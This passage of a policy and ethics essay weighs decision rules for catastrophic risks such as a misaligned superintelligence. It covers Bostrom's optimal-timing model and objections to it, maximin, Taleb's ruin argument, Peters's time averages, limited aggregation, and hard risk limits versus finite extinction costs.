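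Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes. Someone who condemns the certain deaths for either reason can consistently think the gamble is less bad, so the reader's conclusion does not follow. But Bostrom's reply gives no reason to accept the gamble. A company that knowingly launched a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than letting a technology develop.

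### Missing outcomes

The 97% figure also depends on what the model assumes about success, failure and life without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research had an even chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years, overall life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 49%. Bostrom examines a sharp fall in mortality before launch, which lengthens the best pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

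In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers pointed out that failure might also be worse than death. Suppose a tenth of failures left people in servitude for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as a year after success would be good. The break-even risk would then be 88%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable chance of misalignment.

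### Future people

Leaving out future people affects the result far more than any of these changes. At 70 years each, the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate equal about 84 million life-years for every person now alive. If extinction would destroy those years as well, a gain of 1,360 years for each living person justifies an extinction risk of only about one in 62,000.

That figure assumes that humanity would otherwise be safe. If a successful superintelligence would remove a 5% chance of extinction from other causes, launching it would be worthwhile at a risk of up to about 5%. When future people count fully, the choice depends mainly on which extinction risk is greater, and the deaths of individuals during a delay have little effect on it. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, superintelligence would remove them, and research cuts the risk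 from launching it by 10% a year. It is then best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%, instead of 18.6%. Starting from 20%, the wait would be 29 years instead of eight months.

Even modest concern for future people considerably delays the best launch date. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If safety progress were 10% a year, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 20% to about 6%. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. Wherever the simpler timing model had recommended launching within months, the launch moved back by at least four years.

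Another reader applied the argument to earlier generations, who would have had to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Under the simplest formula, people with 40 years left should take an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all. If successive generations had followed this advice, humanity would almost certainly be extinct.

Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting view, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That may well be true, but it doesn't make extinction acceptable to those citizens. They can give distant generations much less weight than themselves and still care a great deal about whether those generations exist.

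### Consent

Besides the missing generations, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model counts people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue. He expects that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. In his view, it would be paternalistic to override such preferences on the grounds that the calculation reveals what people really want. He thinks that launching superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everybody, since that would amount to a ban.

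Häggström's guess about the average person is untested, and people's stated choices about small probabilities can change with the wording of the question. But his point about consent doesn't depend on the guess. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even if the operation would clearly raise the patient's life expectancy, and total life-years contain no information about who agreed to the risk.

Bostrom gave a partial answer when the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that an analysis of the trade-offs can still inform it. He accepted that people have preferences beyond their own lifespan, and noted that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis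 of existential risk, which he had left for future work.

The paper also says that its models don't support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become permanent. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause and insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. The complaint has some force, because the abstract states the comparison with surgery as fact, without limiting it to people who care only about those now alive.

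## Rules that limit trade-offs instead of summing

Häggström's demand for consent limits the risks that a benefit can justify, however large the benefit is. Several other rules do the same, either by forbidding certain risks outright or by not letting small benefits add up to outweigh a grave harm. The difficulty for most of them is that extinction is possible whatever people do.

### Maximin

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is the limiting case of rank-dependent weights, with all the weight on the worst outcome. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bad outcomes are, the second option looks much better.

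The case for maximin depends on Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense under such uncertainty if the chooser also cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and argues that climate change meets all these conditions.

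An earlier article by Sunstein, *Maximin*, lists four conditions under which regulators might find the maximin rule attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour removing it anyway, so maximin adds nothing. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and fat tails. Even in these cases, Sunstein warns that precaution can be very expensive or rule out "miracles" (unlikely but extraordinarily large benefits). For example, removing every worst case from AI would also remove large gains in health, safety and income.

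Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by following maximin. Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, while another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first because its worst case is better. Sunstein finds that choice attractive only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters greatly, as it would if it were a matter of life and death.

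This advice is sensible but hard to follow without some idea of the probabilities. If both options have the same chance of success, the second has the higher expected value whenever that chance is above one in six. A regulator who treats the numbers as utilities and still chooses the first is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. Some economists deny that people are ever unable to assign probabilities. Milton Friedman, following Savage, thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

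Sunstein concedes that complete ignorance is rare and that partial knowledge is often enough to judge a regulation. If one costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the benefits exceed the cost whatever the probabilities are.

Maximin has most trouble when inaction could also be catastrophic. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that risks lie on all sides of a decision, so a rule of universal precaution forbids every option, including inaction. Suppose advanced AI might cause extinction, but without it an engineered pandemic might. Both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, even if the chance of extinction is 50% with one and one in a billion with the other. Breaking the tie in favor of the option less likely to end in extinction requires the probabilities that maximin ignores.

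### Avoiding ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a narrower rule. Under it, nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide unless they are nearly certain it is safe. For harms that stay local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They think the risks of nuclear power are mostly local, but they call for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

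Their most persuasive argument is about repetition. A person who accepts a small risk of ruin because it is small, and survives, has the same reason to accept the next one. If each exposure has an independent chance r of ruin, the chance of ruin within N exposures is given by a formula that Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies to human extinction:

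1 − (1 − r)^N

For a risk of 0.1% taken 1,000 times:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance of ruin is 9.5% after 100 exposures and 99.3% after 5,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion holds only if the risk recurs at a similar level. If the first exposure carried a 0.1% risk and each later exposure carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The argument is also not an objection to a linear sum, which includes the full 63% probability of extinction if the analyst evaluates all 1,000 exposures together.

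Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, because they measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any nonzero chance of ruin would then outweigh every finite benefit. But a 0.1% chance of ruin would be exactly as bad as a 50% chance, since both have an infinite expected loss. Extinction doesn't have to be an infinite loss either. Bostrom's conservative estimate of future lives assumes the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, which makes the loss enormous but finite.

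The most obvious objection is that every option carries some risk. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for more than three billion years. But if ruin is infinitely bad, even a tiny risk of it is infinitely bad, so they can't ignore natural risks and keep their second argument. They also mention the meteorites and volcanoes that caused past mass extinctions.

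Suppose a new technology carries a one-time 0.1% risk of extinction but would remove another danger that has a 0.01% chance of ending humanity each year. Rejecting the technology leaves a risk of about 1% over the next century. A strict rule against any risk of ruin forbids both adopting and rejecting it. A more reasonable version would require the option with the lower total risk, which is adopting the technology, but applying that rule means comparing probabilities, and the burden of proof would no longer fall entirely on the new technology.

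Thorstad points out that calculations about existential risk often ignore such background dangers. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, extinction is eventually certain under every policy, and policies differ only in how long humanity is likely to last. With a background risk of 0.1% a century, humanity can expect to survive for about 1,000 centuries. Taking a single additional 0.1% risk shortens that expected survival by about one century. This is a very large loss, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

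The strict rule also leaves out the benefits lost by following it. Sunstein thinks genetically modified crops are now a badly outdated example of a potential catastrophe, and notes that regulating them aggressively could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

### Time averages

The physicist Ole Peters arrives at a similar limit without assuming that any harm is infinite. He proposes choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over a long time. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, illustrate this with a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is:

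(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

If a fair coin flip multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails, the expected gain is 5% a round. But over a long series, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. The long-run factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

A player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 after 100 rounds, but the median player has 52 cents left and only 14% of players come out ahead. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the expected wealth. Peters and Adamou argue that expected wealth is misleading for any individual because each person lives through only one of the possible histories.

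Players can sometimes do better by staking less or by sharing. If someone stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round, it is multiplied by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, and grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. If three players toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after each round, their wealth grows by 1.6% a round. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, accepts that an average over parallel outcomes is meaningful when people eventually share their resources.

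When a bet multiplies wealth, Peters's rule amounts to maximising expected logarithmic utility. The logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average of its terms approaches:

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053

A negative result means wealth shrinks in the long run. If each toss instead adds $50 or subtracts $40, however much money the player has, the average change per toss approaches the expected gain of $5 over time, so Peters's rule agrees with linear utility. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) adds that people can choose which gamble to play but not how it repeats. By this reasoning, a linear sum suits harms that don't affect later ones, such as separate accidents at a railway crossing, but not losses that compound.

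Suppose a bet doubles a player's wealth with 99.9% probability and otherwise reduces it to zero. The bet multiplies wealth by 1.998 on average, but a player who keeps betting everything will eventually lose it all. Since the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, the rule rejects any bet with a chance of total loss, however large the prize. If extinction counts as zero, the rule forbids any avoidable risk of it. But if every option has some chance of extinction, the rule can't rank them, which is the problem Millner found with climate policies.

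Economists have sharply criticised Peters's theory. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) replies to his criticism of economics, and Erasmus School of Economics' *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal* says his work rests entirely on elementary misunderstandings. The coin toss doesn't refute expected utility, because someone with logarithmic utility would refuse the bet without considering the long run. It is a problem only for people who value money linearly and can keep playing.

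Peters's best argument for averaging over time is that decisions have later consequences. He asks whether a person who makes a supposedly isolated decision dies immediately afterwards. The person usually survives, but everyone dies if a gamble with extinction fails.

### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation restricts how harms and benefits are added across people, not across possible outcomes. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but doing so will make every passenger slightly late. If small harms always add up, enough late passengers would justify letting the man die, but most people think she must stop the train however many passengers it carries.

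In the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's version of the rule, a person's claim to be helped is stronger the more that person stands to lose. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker adds up the claims that count on each side and helps the side with the larger total. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can therefore take priority over saving one from death, but sparing people a delay never can. The main argument for the rule is that nobody experiences the combined delay of all the passengers, whereas the man on the track would lose his life.

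Curran argues that such a rule can make humanity less safe from catastrophe, although it might seem to protect against people who would risk one for many small gains. In her example, a philanthropist can save ten patients from almost certain death or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as treating the patients would.

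Ex ante, each citizen gains only a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death, while each patient is nearly certain to avoid it if treated. To test whether the citizens' claims count, Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He can't refuse to help just because of the tiny chance that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that a claim to be protected from a tiny risk of death doesn't count when someone else faces a large one, so the philanthropist must treat the patients.

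An ex post view would be more favourable to the research if each citizen faced a separate risk. About 50 more people would then die without it, and their claims would be as strong as the patients'. But in this catastrophe either everyone dies or nobody does. There is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference, and Curran discounts each citizen's claim accordingly. A shared risk therefore gets less protection than separate risks with the same expected number of deaths, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

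In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) applies similar reasoning to longtermism, the view that our choices often matter most for their effects on the very distant future. Heikkinen imagines a donor with $1 million who can either save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over several centuries. Limited aggregation favours saving the life.

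Heikkinen compares humanity's survival to the foundation because survival would provide moderate benefits to a vast number of people. Being brought into existence may be a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Even a project certain to prevent extinction might therefore have lower priority than helping the very poor if only future people had claims in its favour. But the billions of people alive today also have claims to be saved from death, and those claims are weak only if the project barely changes the risk.

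In reply to a related objection, Curran says that a high initial risk doesn't strengthen people's claims if each project reduces it only slightly. But then whether the claims count depends on how we group the projects. Each of the 1,000 projects in the earlier portfolio may lower the risk of extinction by too little to count, but together they lower it by one percentage point. Many people would excuse a man who refused to run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so by Curran's test the claims of all 8.3 billion people might count if we consider the projects together.

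Small risks of death cause even more trouble when they are weighed against a certain death. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. On the ex ante view, each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk is too small to count against Ted's death, so the rescuer should save Ted. Francis considers this a decisive objection to the view. Heikkinen concedes that known victims can't have absolute priority and suggests that claims are only one part of morality, but this leaves open how much the other parts count.

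Another repair is to decide which claims count by the size of the harm, and discount for probability only afterwards. Curran rejects this using the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a great deal of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the islander. Under this rule, a delay doesn't count against a death, so no number of passengers could justify the route. The rule would also forbid most ordinary activities that put other people at any risk.

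Francis proposes that a small risk of death should count against certain death in proportion to its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, and a rescuer can either remove that risk or save 100 Texans from certain death. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, since 800 expected deaths are more than 100. When lives are at stake on both sides, this proposal reduces limited aggregation to a linear sum.

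Francis's argument has an uncomfortable implication of its own, since it allows the kind of trade that people adopt limited aggregation largely to avoid. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. A rescuer can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. It is permissible to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death, so a broken finger can be weighed against the risk from one ticket. Francis argues that this must still be true when there are 99 million ticket holders, because nobody's individual risk has changed. The rescuer may then prevent the broken fingers, even though there is a 99% chance that somebody will die.

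Curran suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that both supports saving the man on the track and allows people to work on catastrophic risks.

### Hard limits and large finite weights

A *hard limit*, such as the frequency–fatality lines for chemical plants, forbids options that cross some threshold, whatever their benefits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines value as "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", but leaves formulas and calibration to later work. The alternative is to keep the linear sum and give extinction a very large finite cost. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) describes Weitzman's approach to climate change as precautionary in this sense, because it stays within expected utility but includes a "value of statistical civilization".

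The two methods can lead to the same choices. Suppose a government is considering three technologies and limits the total risk of extinction to 0.1%. Another government sets no limit but counts extinction as a loss of 100,000 units.

| Technology | Benefit | Risk of extinction | Expected cost of extinction | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.05% | 50 | +50 |
| B | 60 | 0.02% | 20 | +40 |
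| C | 40 | 0.05% | 50 | −10 |

All three together would exceed the limit, so the first government gets the most benefit by adopting A and B. The second government adopts the same two because they have positive net benefits. Either lowering the limit to 0.02% or raising the cost of extinction to 250,000 would leave only B. A government that sets a limit therefore also implicitly puts a price on extinction.

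The two methods can give different answers when the options change. If a fourth technology had a benefit of 10,000 and a risk of 0.11%, the limit would forbid it, while using the finite cost would strongly favour it. If C were the only technology available, the limit would allow it, even though at a cost of 100,000 its expected harm exceeds its benefit. A hard limit can thus be too strict when benefits are large and too lenient when they are small. It also has to apply to the combined risk of all the technologies, because each of the first three would pass a separate limit of 0.1%.

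A hard limit has the advantage that a developer can't get around it by exaggerating a technology's benefits. Governments also don't have to agree on a value for civilisation, which Frank considers a major difficulty. For example, nobody has settled whether that value is just the sum of the lives involved. But Frank also argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to be honest about catastrophic uncertainty, and assigning a finite cost to a catastrophe makes it easier to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

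Neither method can correct a mistaken estimate of the risk. If B's true risk were 0.2% instead of the estimated 0.02%, both governments would adopt a technology that their own rules should have led them to reject.
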